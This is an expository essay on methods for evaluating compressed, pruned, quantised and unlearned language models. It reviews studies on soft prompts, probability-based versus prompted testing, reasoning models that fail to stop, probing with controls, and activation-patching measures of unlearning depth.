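A solved example gives a model only a little help. In a study first released in 2023, Hoang and colleagues used a stronger kind of help to test whether compression makes models forget knowledge or displaces it. They compressed two models by rounding their weights to 3 bits or setting half of the weights to zero, then compared two repairs.

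One repair was a soft prompt, a series of artificial tokens placed before every question. Each token is a list of 4,096 numbers that doesn't correspond to any word, and training adjusts these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed. The other repair was LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. Hoang and colleagues reasoned that if the prompt worked as well as LoRA, the knowledge must have been displaced, because a prompt can't restore knowledge the model has lost.

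They trained both repairs on about 41 million tokens of general text. Their version of the soft prompt, called Inference-time Dynamic Prompting, picks one of two trained prompts for each question. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests.

| Model | Compressed | Best LoRA result | Dynamic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7b, 3 bits | 57.55% | 58.06% | 58.79% |
| OPT-6.7b, 3 bits | 51.47% | 52.16% | 52.17% |
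| Llama-7b, half pruned | 57.23% | 57.63% | 57.53% |
| OPT-6.7b, half pruned | 51.74% | 51.79% | 52.18% |

The prompts raised accuracy by about 1 point in the 3-bit models and 0.4 points in the pruned ones. The gains were larger on some tests of factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, for example, the 3-bit Llama model's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 36.4%. Hoang and colleagues concluded that their experiments strongly support displacement.

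Gains this small can't support such a general conclusion. The results tables don't include scores for the uncompressed models, so a reader can't tell from them how much of the loss the prompts repaired. The prompt's 1.2-point gain for Llama-7b would be a full recovery if compression had lowered the score by 1.2 points, but if compression had lowered it by 6 points, four fifths of the loss would remain and might be forgotten knowledge.

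It is also unclear whether the gain is a recovery. The dynamic prompt contains about 614,000 trained numbers and can hold far more information than an instruction in plain words. Training may have added information that helps on these tests but has nothing to do with the damage. Training the same kind of prompt for the uncompressed model and comparing the gains would help test this.

The comparison with LoRA also does little to distinguish forgotten knowledge from displaced knowledge, because both hypotheses predict much the same result. If compression had erased thousands of facts, 41 million tokens of general text would mention few of them, so LoRA could not restore them either, and both repairs would produce small gains. To separate the two hypotheses, the evaluator would have to train LoRA on text that contains the missing facts and check that it can restore them.

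Hoang and colleagues show that an input can slightly improve a compressed model without changing its weights, and with less overhead than LoRA. Wen and colleagues' result with a single untrained example is better evidence for displacement because much less help produced a much larger gain, although the answers were in the prompt.

### Comparing probabilities and asking questions

An evaluator can offer a model the same two options in more than one way. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". To test whether a model has learned that "keys" takes a plural verb, an evaluator can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the beginning of the sentence and ask the model which word is most likely to follow. The comparison uses what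 the model computes whenever it continues a text, while the question also requires the model to understand the request and apply what it has learned to a quotation.

Hu and Levy compared prompting with direct comparison of probabilities in six models, on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Comparing probabilities nearly always did at least as well as prompting. The less a prompt resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the probabilities. They concluded that a model's failure to answer questions about language is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the underlying rule. They also suggested that if language models have a competence distinct from their performance, the probabilities they give to text reflect that competence, and their replies to prompts are performance.

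The linguist Roni Katzir holds that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because extra time and resources don't help it correct a mistake. Hu and Levy point out that models do correct some errors when they can write out their reasoning first. This also limits their own proposal, because a model may give the right result of a long calculation a low probability until it has written out the working. Probabilities measured before then can understate what the model can do.

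In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared written answers with forced choice, where the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. Both formats draw on the same probabilities, but a model can choose correctly even if these are imprecise and it would almost never write the right answer itself. Hu and Frank call the difference in scores the demand gap.

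Across 13 models with 1 to 70 billion weights, the gap was generally larger in smaller models, both in this comparison and in the one between direct probabilities and questions about language. In one model tested at ten stages of its training, abilities appeared earlier in the easier formats. However, the gap hardly changed with size in one family of models, and the effect was not statistically significant for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Still, the pattern gives a reason to expect damage to show up first in the harder format, since a damaged model may have less capacity left for the extra demands of a test.

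The results for Wen and colleagues' smaller Qwen models don't contradict this, because that study compared how much pruning lowered scores in each format, whereas Hu and Frank compared two formats in the same model.

#### No format is easiest for every model

Later work found the opposite order for some larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights did better when the researchers compared the sentences' probabilities, while models with 70 billion or more did better when asked about the sentences.

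The two methods also disagreed about individual sentences more than you would expect from their high scores. Their agreement beyond chance was only about 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If each method were right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of the pairs by chance, and a value of 0.25 would mean they agreed on only 86.5%. Song and colleagues also found that a model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than a very similar model's replies would be expected to. They conclude that the knowledge a model uses to answer questions about language is real but distinct from the knowledge it uses to produce language.

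Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found larger reversals with sentences whose meaning depends on stress. If Mary gave her teacher one book and her friend another, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. All 17 models did better than chance when Pasternak compared probabilities, but the small models did badly when asked to choose. However, asking Gemma 4 31B which sentence was better gave the best result, 95.3%.

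Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely mark stress in their own writing, so both sentences are improbable and comparing their probabilities becomes unreliable. How likely the model is to write the sentences doesn't matter when they are part of the question. To test this, Pasternak marked the stressed word with random symbols instead of capitals or bold type, which made the sentences even less like normal output. Accuracy fell more for the probability comparisons than for the direct choices.

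An evaluator should therefore try both methods on the intact model before using either on the degraded one. If the intact model scores 95% when asked and 80% when scored by its probabilities, asking is the easier format for that model and that material. A degraded model may pass with one method and fail with the other. Pasternak compares the two methods to comprehension and production, and a change to the weights could damage one more than the other. A product that ranks sentences other people have written depends mainly on comprehension, while one that drafts its own text needs production.

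## Check whether the model reaches the answer but fails to finish

A reasoning model writes out its working, ends it with a special marker and then gives its answer. The model may reach the right result in its working but keep going until it runs out of tokens. The grading script then finds no final answer and gives no credit.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, looked for this failure in pruned models. They pruned six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights to between 10% and 70% sparsity, mostly with SparseGPT. They tested the models on 262 of the harder problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics; 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a harder contest for high-school students; and 95 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, limiting each attempt to 16,384 tokens.

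### Sort the outcomes into three groups

Nguyen and colleagues kept only the problems that the intact model had solved. They sorted the pruned model's attempts into correct, finished but wrong, and unfinished, meaning the model didn't end its reasoning within the limit. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ("the 7B model" below).

| Test | Sparsity | Correct | Unfinished | Finished but wrong |
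|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| MATH-500 | 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |
| MATH-500 | 70% | 26% | 67% | 7% |
| AIME | 50% | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| AIME | 60% | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50% | 65% | 11% | 24% |
| LiveCodeBench | 60% | 25% | 48% | 27% |

When sparsity rose from 50% to 60%, the share of correct answers on MATH-500 fell by 13.9 points. More unfinished attempts accounted for 13.0 of those points, and more wrong answers for the other 0.9.

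Pruning may not have caused most of the wrong answers. The models choose tokens partly at random, so they don't solve the same problems each time. At 10% sparsity, the 7B model's accuracy on all 262 problems was almost the same as the intact model's (84.7% versus 85.1%), yet it gave wrong answers to 5% of the problems that the intact model had solved. Running the intact model a second time would show how many of these errors to expect from random sampling alone.

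The other two tests give less support to the idea that pruned models can still reason. On LiveCodeBench at 50% sparsity, the 7B model finished with a wrong program about twice as often as it failed to finish. On AIME, the two failures were equally common.

### How much of the loss is recoverable

Nguyen and colleagues then used a program to search the unfinished traces (the text of the model's reasoning) for the right answer after phrases such as "the answer is" or "so we get". A separate language model checked 250 traces and agreed with the program on 96%. At 60% sparsity, 41.4% of the 7B model's unfinished MATH-500 traces contained the right answer. It typically first appeared after about 2,100 tokens, 13% of the way through.

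It is tempting to multiply 16.8% by 41.4% and conclude that 7.0 of the 22.2 lost points are recoverable. But the 16.8% covers only problems that the intact model solved, while the 41.4% covers all unfinished traces. About a third of those came from problems that the intact model had failed. Using all 262 problems puts everything on the same denominator:

- The intact model solved 85.1% and the pruned model 70.2%, a loss of 14.9 points.
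- The pruned model left 21.8% unfinished, and 41.4% of that is 9.0 points.
- The recoverable share is therefore 9.0 / 14.9, or about 60%.

Nguyen and colleagues' own estimate is lower. They calculate that crediting the right answers in unfinished traces would raise accuracy to 75.2%, recovering about a third of the loss. Their text and their table's caption give different descriptions of the rule for finding answers, and a stricter rule could explain the gap between the two estimates.

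Both figures assume that somebody picks the right answer out of the trace, as with Wen and colleagues' ten samples. A trace may state several answers, and a user wouldn't know which to believe. The other 58.6% of unfinished traces did not contain the right answer, so they provide no evidence that the model could solve those problems.

#### Stop the model and ask for its answer

Forcing an answer avoids the need for an answer key. On MATH-500, Nguyen and colleagues cut off any reasoning that reached 8,192 tokens, added the end-of-reasoning marker and prompted the model to answer. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the score the model would have received if right answers in its unfinished traces had counted.

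| Model and sparsity | Unaided | Forced answer | Right answers in traces credited | Intact, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 60% | 15.5% | 34.7% | 32.6% | 75.2% |
| 7B, 60% | 70.2% | 75.0% | 75.2% | 85.1% |
| 7B, 70% | 21.9% | 43.3% | 43.7% | 85.1% |
| 14B, 60% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 70.0% | 88.4% |

The two middle columns are close in every row. When stopped, the models could apparently give about as many right answers as their unfinished traces contained, without being told which were right. Forcing an answer didn't help the intact 7B model, whose score went from 85.1% to 84.2%, so the gain is specific to the damaged versions. At both 60% and 70% sparsity, forcing an answer recovers about a third of the 7B model's loss, so a third is the best-supported estimate on MATH-500.

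Forcing an answer helped much less on harder tests. At 60% sparsity, it left the 7B model's AIME score at 22.5% and raised its LiveCodeBench score only from 14.7% to 16.3%, compared with 59.2% for the intact model.

### Accuracy among finished answers

When the pruned 7B model finished a MATH-500 problem that the intact model had solved, it was right 95.3% of the time at 50% sparsity and 93.5% at 60%. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that much of its reasoning ability survives. These figures probably overstate the model's ability, because it is more likely to finish easier problems, which need less working. As pruning gets heavier, the hard problems go unfinished and are left out of the calculation.

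Nguyen and colleagues' AIME results show how large this selection bias can be. The researchers let the unfinished attempts continue to 65,536 tokens, four times the original limit, so that more attempts at the hard problems finished.

| 7B model | Token limit | Finished | Right among finished | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 16,384 | 80.0% | 53.1% | 42.5% |
| Intact | 65,536 | 96.7% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
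| 50% pruned | 16,384 | 57.5% | 52.2% | 30.0% |
| 50% pruned | 65,536 | 87.5% | 35.2% | 30.8% |

The two models' accuracy among finished answers differs by 8.8 points with the longer limit but only 0.9 points with the shorter one, so the shorter limit makes pruning look almost harmless. For the 14B model, pruning even appears to help under the shorter limit. Its accuracy among finished answers rose from 61.9% when intact to 68.1% at 60% sparsity, although its overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 26.7%.

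Restricting the comparison to problems that the intact model solved reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since those problems also vary in difficulty. An evaluator can report a range instead. On the MATH-500 problems that the intact 7B model solved, the 60% pruned version scores 77.8% if all its unfinished attempts are counted as wrong and 94.6% if all are counted as right. Calculating the intact model's accuracy on only the problems that the pruned model finished also helps.

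### Why the model doesn't stop

#### A larger token budget

The fourfold budget also tests whether the models only needed a higher limit, as in the puzzle experiments. At 50% sparsity, 36 of the 7B model's 51 unfinished AIME attempts finished under the new limit, but accuracy rose by less than one point. At 60%, only 10 of 68 finished, and none was right. At 70%, none of the 97 finished. The original limit therefore explains almost none of the lost accuracy.

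This result also limits how far Nguyen and colleagues' explanation applies to AIME. Most of the unfinished attempts at 50% sparsity eventually stopped, and nearly all of them gave wrong answers. The intact model did no better, finishing 20 of its 24 long attempts and getting none right. Problems that take these models more than 16,384 tokens are probably too hard for them even without pruning.

#### Replaying the intact model's reasoning

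Pruning might have damaged whatever makes a model end its reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by replaying another model's text:

1. They took traces in which the intact model had finished with the right answer.
2. They fed each trace to the pruned model, up to the point where the intact model had stopped.
3. They measured the probability that the pruned model gave to the end-of-reasoning marker as the next token.

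| Model and test | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity | 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME | 0.998 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.040 |
| 14B, AIME | 0.995 | 0.854 | 0.073 |
| 14B, MATH-500 | 0.998 | 0.907 | 0.130 |

At 50% and 60% sparsity, the marker was usually the most probable token. At 70%, the signal was much weaker, and the 7B model typically ranked the marker between sixth and eighth. The models gave the marker almost no probability more than 50 tokens earlier, so they did not have a general tendency to stop at any point. Even at 70%, the marker was far more probable at the right point than at those earlier ones.

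In this test the pruned model receives a complete solution and only has to recognise that it is complete. This is easier than producing a solution, just as picking an answer from a list is easier than coming up with one. For example, at 70% sparsity another of the models, OpenThinker3-7B, still gave the marker an average probability of 0.58 on MATH-500, but it left unfinished 99% of the problems that its intact version had solved.

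The models may also be responding to the closing phrases of a solution rather than its content. An evaluator could check this by replaying traces with a crucial step removed but the last few sentences unchanged. If the probability stays the same, the model is reacting to the wording.

#### Repeating or moving on

The third test measures whether pruning makes a model more inclined to repeat itself. Nguyen and colleagues found the points in the intact model's traces where a paragraph begins with a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". At each point they compared two ways to continue, scoring the first 32 tokens of each:

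preference = log P(repeat the previous paragraph) − log P(write the intact model's next paragraph)

A negative value means that the model gives the new paragraph a higher probability than the repetition. On AIME, the 7B model's average rose from −15.3 when intact to −11.9 at 50% sparsity, −9.6 at 60% and −5.0 at 70%. Pruning therefore weakened the model's tendency to move on, but even at −5.0 the new paragraph is about 150 times as probable as the repetition. The shift was similar at randomly chosen paragraphs.

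A model that has become worse at mathematics could show the same shift. The new paragraph is the next step the intact model wrote, so any damage that makes this step harder to find lowers its probability, while copying the previous paragraph stays easy. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the 7B model's overall uncertainty about the next token hardly changed, but this uncertainty can stay the same even when the model's next step is worse.

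A follow-up experiment separates solving from stopping more cleanly. Nguyen and colleagues gave the pruned model the intact model's reasoning up to a point where it already contained the right answer, then let the pruned model continue. On 80 MATH-500 problems, the pruned 7B model failed to finish 2% of these continuations at 50% sparsity, 15% at 60%, and 65% at 70%. Because the intact model had already solved the problems, these failures are good evidence of a separate difficulty with stopping.

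### Steering the model towards an answer

Nguyen and colleagues built a repair from continuations of the same kind, generated on mathematics problems that they did not use for testing. They averaged the model's activations separately over continuations that finished and ones that didn't, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the activations of one layer at every token makes the model more likely to finish. Subtracting it makes the model less likely to finish, and a strong enough subtraction reduced the share of LiveCodeBench attempts that the 7B model at 60% sparsity finished from 34.2% to 1.8%.

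At 60% sparsity, steering raised the share of finished attempts by 11.2 points but accuracy by only 3.7, averaged over the six models and three tests. On MATH-500, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73.7%. Steering also raised the intact model's score, from 85.1% to 86.3%, so the gap between them narrowed only from 14.9 to 12.6 points.

Some of the apparent recoveries were luck. At 60% sparsity, steering corrected about 31% of the unfinished MATH-500 attempts by the three DeepSeek-Qwen models, while rerunning the unsteered models with a different random seed corrected 17%. Among attempts that had finished with a wrong answer, steering corrected about 31% and rerunning about 32%. This is consistent with steering helping a model stop without improving its reasoning.

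Making a model finish doesn't guarantee a better answer. Nguyen and colleagues also tried preventing the model from repeating any 32-token sequence. At 60% sparsity, the share of AIME attempts that the 14B model finished rose from 39.2% to 70.0%, but its accuracy went from 26.7% to 25.0%.

At higher sparsity, retraining helped much more than steering. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the surviving weights of the 60% pruned 7B model, its LiveCodeBench score rose from 14.7% to 33.4%. Steering raised it to only 19.5%. They conclude that heavy pruning destroys some of the ability. But the retraining used solutions written by the intact 14B model, so the 7B model may have learned something new as well as recovered what it had lost.

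### Whether committing to an answer is part of reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues treat stopping as separate from reasoning. That is reasonable if a model reaches 12, checks it, and then repeats 12 until it runs out of tokens. It is less reasonable if the model reaches 12, produces an argument for 15, returns to 12 and never settles on an answer, because choosing between candidate answers is part of solving a problem.

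Models also abandon right answers for reasons unrelated to pruning. *ARBOR* (2026), a study of errors in long reasoning, found that between a sixth and a third of failing traces contained a correct solution. Most of these went on to a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes work by Zhou and colleagues on cases where further reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. In over 67% of these cases, the model explicitly reconsidered before abandoning its approach. Some of the pruned models' unfinished traces would probably have ended the same way.

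To tell whether a model had already reached its answer, an evaluator can stop the same trace at several points, such as every 2,000 tokens, and ask for an answer each time. If the answer stays at 12 from 4,000 tokens onwards, the model had reached its answer by then and was only failing to stop. If the answer keeps changing, the model hadn't finished solving the problem. The claim written down before testing should also specify whether an external stop counts as permitted help. A company can easily add one to its own product, but that doesn't help someone who runs the weights without it.

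### Quantised models that loop

Quantisation can have similar effects, but failing to stop explains only some of them. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to 2 bits and gave the models a limit of about 32,000 tokens. They distinguish a path-finding failure, in which the model starts to loop before giving any answer, from a commitment failure, in which it starts to loop after giving one. Both became more common at 2 bits. A commitment failure doesn't imply that the model was right, because the answer it gave before looping may be wrong.

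As with the pruned models, extra tokens didn't help the 2-bit version of the 32B model. Alimaskina and colleagues raised the limit from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The intact model improved, but the 2-bit version wrote far more and was hardly more accurate.

The last column of the table gives the 2-bit model's score with every unfinished trace counted as correct, which shows how much of the loss unfinished reasoning could explain at most.

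| Qwen3-32B | Intact | 2-bit | Unfinished at 2 bits | Highest possible 2-bit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 88.5% | 77.5% | 2.0% | 79.5% |
| MATH-500 | 93.0% | 65.0% | 15.8% | 80.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.2% | 42.9% | 19.2% | 62.1% |
| AIME 2026 | 70.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Even if every unfinished trace had ended in a correct answer, the 2-bit model would have scored below the intact model on every test. On WinoGrande, which tests common sense, it finished 98% of its traces and still lost 11 points, so almost all of that loss consists of wrong answers. On MATH-500, at least 12 of the 28 lost points must come from something other than unfinished traces. The smaller model finished only 23.6% of its MATH-500 traces, so the same calculation can't rule out unfinished traces as the cause of its entire drop from 92.4% to 17.2%.

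Alimaskina and colleagues raised that 17.2% to 74.2% with a method they call loop rescue. When the model starts to loop, a program returns the answer the model gave before the loop. If there was no earlier answer, the intact model solves the problem from the beginning. The 74.2% therefore combines the work of two models and doesn't measure what the 2-bit model can do alone. To measure that, an evaluator would count only the answers that came from the 2-bit model.

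Reducing a model to 2 bits does not always make it loop more. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) studied a model that divides some of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Removing experts caused loops, but going from 4 bits to 2 with all the experts in place caused no additional loops on the 120 problems tested. The effect of lower precision on looping may depend on the model's size and the rounding method, so an evaluator has to measure it for each model.

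Undamaged reasoning models loop too, so a degraded model's loop count means little without the intact model's count. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed AIME traces from the unpruned version of the 7B model that Nguyen and colleagues pruned. Loops appeared in 52% of these traces under greedy decoding and 38% under random sampling. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) also found that loops are especially common with greedy decoding. More random sampling removed most loops, but smaller models trained on a larger model's reasoning still wrote much longer answers than the larger model. An evaluator should therefore test both the intact and the degraded model with the developer's recommended sampling settings, and compare the length of their reasoning as well as the number of loops.

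## Look for the information inside the model

A degraded model may give the wrong answer in every format and still compute something close to the right one along the way. An evaluator can look for this information by training a probe on the model's activations. The evaluator can also use activation patching, which means copying the activations into another model to see what effect they have there.

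### Train and test a probe

*LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to a model's outputs, uses a typical recipe:

1. Pair each question with a right answer and a wrong one, taken from the model's own mistakes where possible.
2. Run the model on each question and answer, and record the activations at the last token in every layer.
3. For each layer, train a classifier to predict from the activations whether the answer is right.
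4. Choose the best layer on a second set of questions and test it on a third.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Take the firm that rounded its catalogue model to 4 bits, and suppose a layer has only two activations. The trained probe has weights 2 and −1, with b = 0. One product has a 24-month warranty.

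| Answer shown to the model | Activations | Score | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 and 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 12 months | 0.3 and 1.1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The probe counts anything above 0.5 as right, so it classifies both answers correctly. If it correctly classifies 234 of 300 answers about products it was not trained on, its held-out accuracy is 78%, against a chance level of 50%.

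A probe's accuracy counts only on held-out examples. A real layer may have 4,096 activations, and with 200 training examples a linear probe can almost always fit every label, even random ones. *LUMOS* reports the average probability that the probe gives to right answers. A probe that gave 0.9 to every answer would score very well on that measure, so an evaluator should also report the average for wrong answers.

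### Compare the probe with controls

A held-out accuracy of 78% is hard to interpret alone. The firm could train the same kind of probe under other conditions and get results like these:

| What the probe was trained on | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4-bit model, real labels | 78% |
| 4-bit model, random labels | 51% |
| Untrained network | 61% |
| Never-trained reference | 75% |

Random labels should bring accuracy down to about 50%. A higher score suggests that the same items appear in both the training and test sets and that the probe has memorised them. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the labels ten times and averages the results, which makes the control depend less on luck.

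Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more demanding version for tasks in which words recur. In a test of parts of speech, for example, each word gets a random label and keeps it throughout, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. They call the difference selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

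Low selectivity has more than one explanation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. The paper questions whether such a score comes from the probe alone, since the model's activations may also help to identify each word.

An untrained network has the same architecture and random weights. It contains no learned information, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, so a probe can use any pattern in the wording. In the firm's case, such patterns are enough for the probe to score 61%.

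The reference model was never trained on the catalogue, but it still scores 75% from general knowledge, such as 24 months being a common warranty for a kettle. The 4-bit model scores only 3 points higher, which is within sampling error on 300 answers, so the probe gives no good evidence that the 4-bit model still holds the catalogue information. If the reference had scored 55%, the evidence would have been strong.

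### Why a successful probe does not show an ability

A flexible probe may do the task itself. If a model's activations contain the numbers 23 and 34, a multi-layer probe could learn to add them, even if the model never does. Linear probes reduce this risk because they can only compute weighted sums of the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging.

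The model may also not use the information a probe finds. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it affects the output. Yetman's example of the map of Toronto illustrates the difference. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one probe for whether a mathematics problem is solvable and another for what the model says about its solvability. Both probes worked, and they relied on different directions in the activations.

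Sometimes a probe is unnecessary because the information reaches the output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" to every question about validity, and so scored exactly 50%. The difference between its "yes" and "no" logits still ranked valid cases above invalid ones, with a score of 0.887 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Moving the threshold for "yes" raised accuracy to 81% without access to the model's inner layers. Evaluators should try adjusting the threshold before training a probe.

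### Why a failed probe does not show absence

A linear probe can miss information that the model encodes in a more complicated way. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) describes an experiment by Elazar and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. The researchers removed from the early layers everything that a linear classifier could use to identify a property, such as a word's part of speech. The property often became readable again in later layers, probably because some of the information had survived in a nonlinear form that a linear probe at the early layers would have missed.

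A probe may also fail because the evaluator looked at the wrong layer or token, or used too few examples. Each model needs its own probe, because damage to the weights can change how a model encodes a fact. A probe trained on the intact model may then fail on the degraded one even if the fact is still there.

### Is a probe's score a measure of competence?

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) treats what a probe can read inside a model as competence and the model's prompted answers as performance. The researchers tested base and chat versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on sentence pairs such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". On syntax, probes scored 97% and prompting scored 56.1%, barely above chance. Comparing the two sentences' probabilities gave results in between. The researchers suggest that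 probing could serve as a "reliable ground truth" for competence, which goes beyond Hu and Levy's view that sentence probabilities reflect competence.

The comparison favours the probe, because it learned from four fifths of the labelled sentences in each round, whereas the prompt included no examples. A model that always answered "1" would score about 50% when prompted, even if its logits separated the sentences well. Using the same labels to fit a threshold to the prompted model's logits would have made the comparison fairer.

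He and colleagues did include a control. They gave each sentence a random vector in place of its activations, trained a probe on these vectors and lowered the real score if that probe beat chance:

corrected score = probe score × (1 + (0.5 − control score) / 0.5)

A probe score of 0.90 with a control score of 0.55 becomes 0.81 after correction. But the control uses random vectors, which contain no information about the words in a sentence. The English grammar set has 1,000 pairs for each of its 67 tasks, so the same kind of error recurs many times, and a probe might learn to spot it from the words alone. Running the probe on an untrained network would have tested for this.

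The results are evidence of a gap between the information in a model and what its prompted answers show. Chat training barely changed the probe scores but improved the prompted answers about grammar. The probe scores alone don't establish competence, because they don't show that the model can use the information.

### Causal probing

Davies and colleagues define competence by what information a model uses to do a task. In causal probing, the evaluator trains a probe for some property, changes the activations just enough for the probe to read a different value, and lets the model finish its calculation. To complete "orangutans are ___" with "primates", a model needs information about the relation between a kind of animal and its wider group, but not about whether the noun is plural. A competent model's answer should therefore change when the evaluator changes the relation inside the model,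 but not when the evaluator changes the plural. This resembles Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, except that the evaluator changes the activations instead of the question.

They measure competence by the average agreement between the model's answers after such changes and the answers that the task's structure requires. They tried this on two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, with 14 kinds of relation between words. But a change aimed at one property can damage others, so the model's answer may change because of that damage rather than because of the intended property.

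### Copy activations from one model to another

Activation patching avoids training a classifier. The evaluator records activations in one run, puts them in place of the corresponding activations in another run, and lets the second run continue. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes the usual version, with one model and two inputs, from cross-model patching, with two models and the same input. Cross-model patching suits degraded models, and its meaning depends on the direction of the copy:

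| Copy from | Copy into | If the right answer appears |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | Degraded model | The degraded model's later layers can still use the information, but the intact model supplied it |
| Degraded model | Intact model | The degraded model's activations are good enough for healthy layers, though the intact model may have filled gaps |
| Degraded model | Never-trained reference | The information came from the degraded model |

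In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) transferred an activation vector into a model that had never been trained on the tested information, although the vector came from an intact model. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all the invented authors in TOFU and another on all but 5% of them. The second copy predicted answers about the missing authors one token at a time and got 61% of tokens right, since many are predictable from the sentence. With a single activation vector from the first copy, it got 100% of tokens right.

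The 100% result is not very informative by itself, because a vector copied at the last layer almost completely determines the output. The more informative result is that copying often worked from an earlier layer, which varied widely between tokens. A probe or patch at one fixed layer could therefore miss many facts. Using an unlearned model as the donor would test what that model retains.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

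*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) turns cross-model patching into a score from 0 to 1. The method uses the full model, trained on all the data, a retain model, trained without the forget set, and the unlearned model. It copies activations only into the full model, at the positions where that model predicts the answer's tokens.

In the first stage, they copy in the retain model's activations, one layer at a time, and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. A large drop means that the full model holds something at that layer which the retain model lacks. They ignore layers with a drop of 0.05 or less. In the second stage, they repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's activations:

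erasure at a layer = drop with unlearned model / drop with retain model, limited to between 0 and 1

depth score = sum of (retain drop × erasure) / sum of retain drops

Suppose two layers carry a fact. The retain model's activations cause drops of 0.8 and 1.2, and the unlearned model's cause drops of 0.2 and 0.9. Erasure is 0.25 at the first layer and 0.75 at the second, and the depth score is (0.8 × 0.25 + 1.2 × 0.75) / 2.0 = 0.55. The model's overall score is the average depth score over all questions.

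A score near 0 means shallow removal, in which the output has changed but the activations still contain the fact. A score of 1 means that they contain no more of it than the retain model's activations do. A cutoff of 0.77 best separated 30 models that had seen the forget set from 30 that had not. Intermediate scores also make sense, since a model with 1 billion weights that had seen only half of the forget set scored 0.496.

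Lee and colleagues produced 150 models by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with various settings. The table shows the depth score for each method's best setting, which they chose without using that score.

| Method | What the training does | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Imitates a copy of the model with the right token's logit lowered | 0.871 |
| AltPO | Prefers a plausible alternative to the right answer | 0.816 |
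| SimNPO | Penalises the right answer, adjusted for length | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | Prefers "I don't know" to the right answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | Displaces activations at one layer | 0.667 |
| NPO | Penalises the right answer relative to the original model | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | Trains on "I don't know" as the answer | 0.251 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO pass the cutoff, and UNDIAL's high score doesn't prove clean removal. Tests for whether a model has seen particular text gave very different results for UNDIAL and the retain model. The depth score is capped at 1, so it can't distinguish a model that has lost the facts from one with activations damaged far beyond that point.

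Depth also varied between questions. In one IdkNLL model, yes/no answers averaged 0.624, but names, book titles and other kinds of answer all scored below 0.05. The model had learned to write "I don't know", but its activations still contained almost everything needed to name the author.

In the study, one method failed to read information that was still in the model. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations directly into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. For the answer "historical fiction", it gave an erasure score of 0.801, while patching gave 0.209. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had shifted the activations into a form that the model's remaining layers could read but the lens could not.

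However, the full model can already produce the answer and keeps its own activations for the question, so a faint trace from the unlearned model might be enough to let it complete the rest. The first stage limits this problem by showing that the full model can't recover the answer from the retain model's activations, but a low depth score still doesn't show that the unlearned model could produce the answer by itself. The main results also come from one small model and short answers about invented authors.

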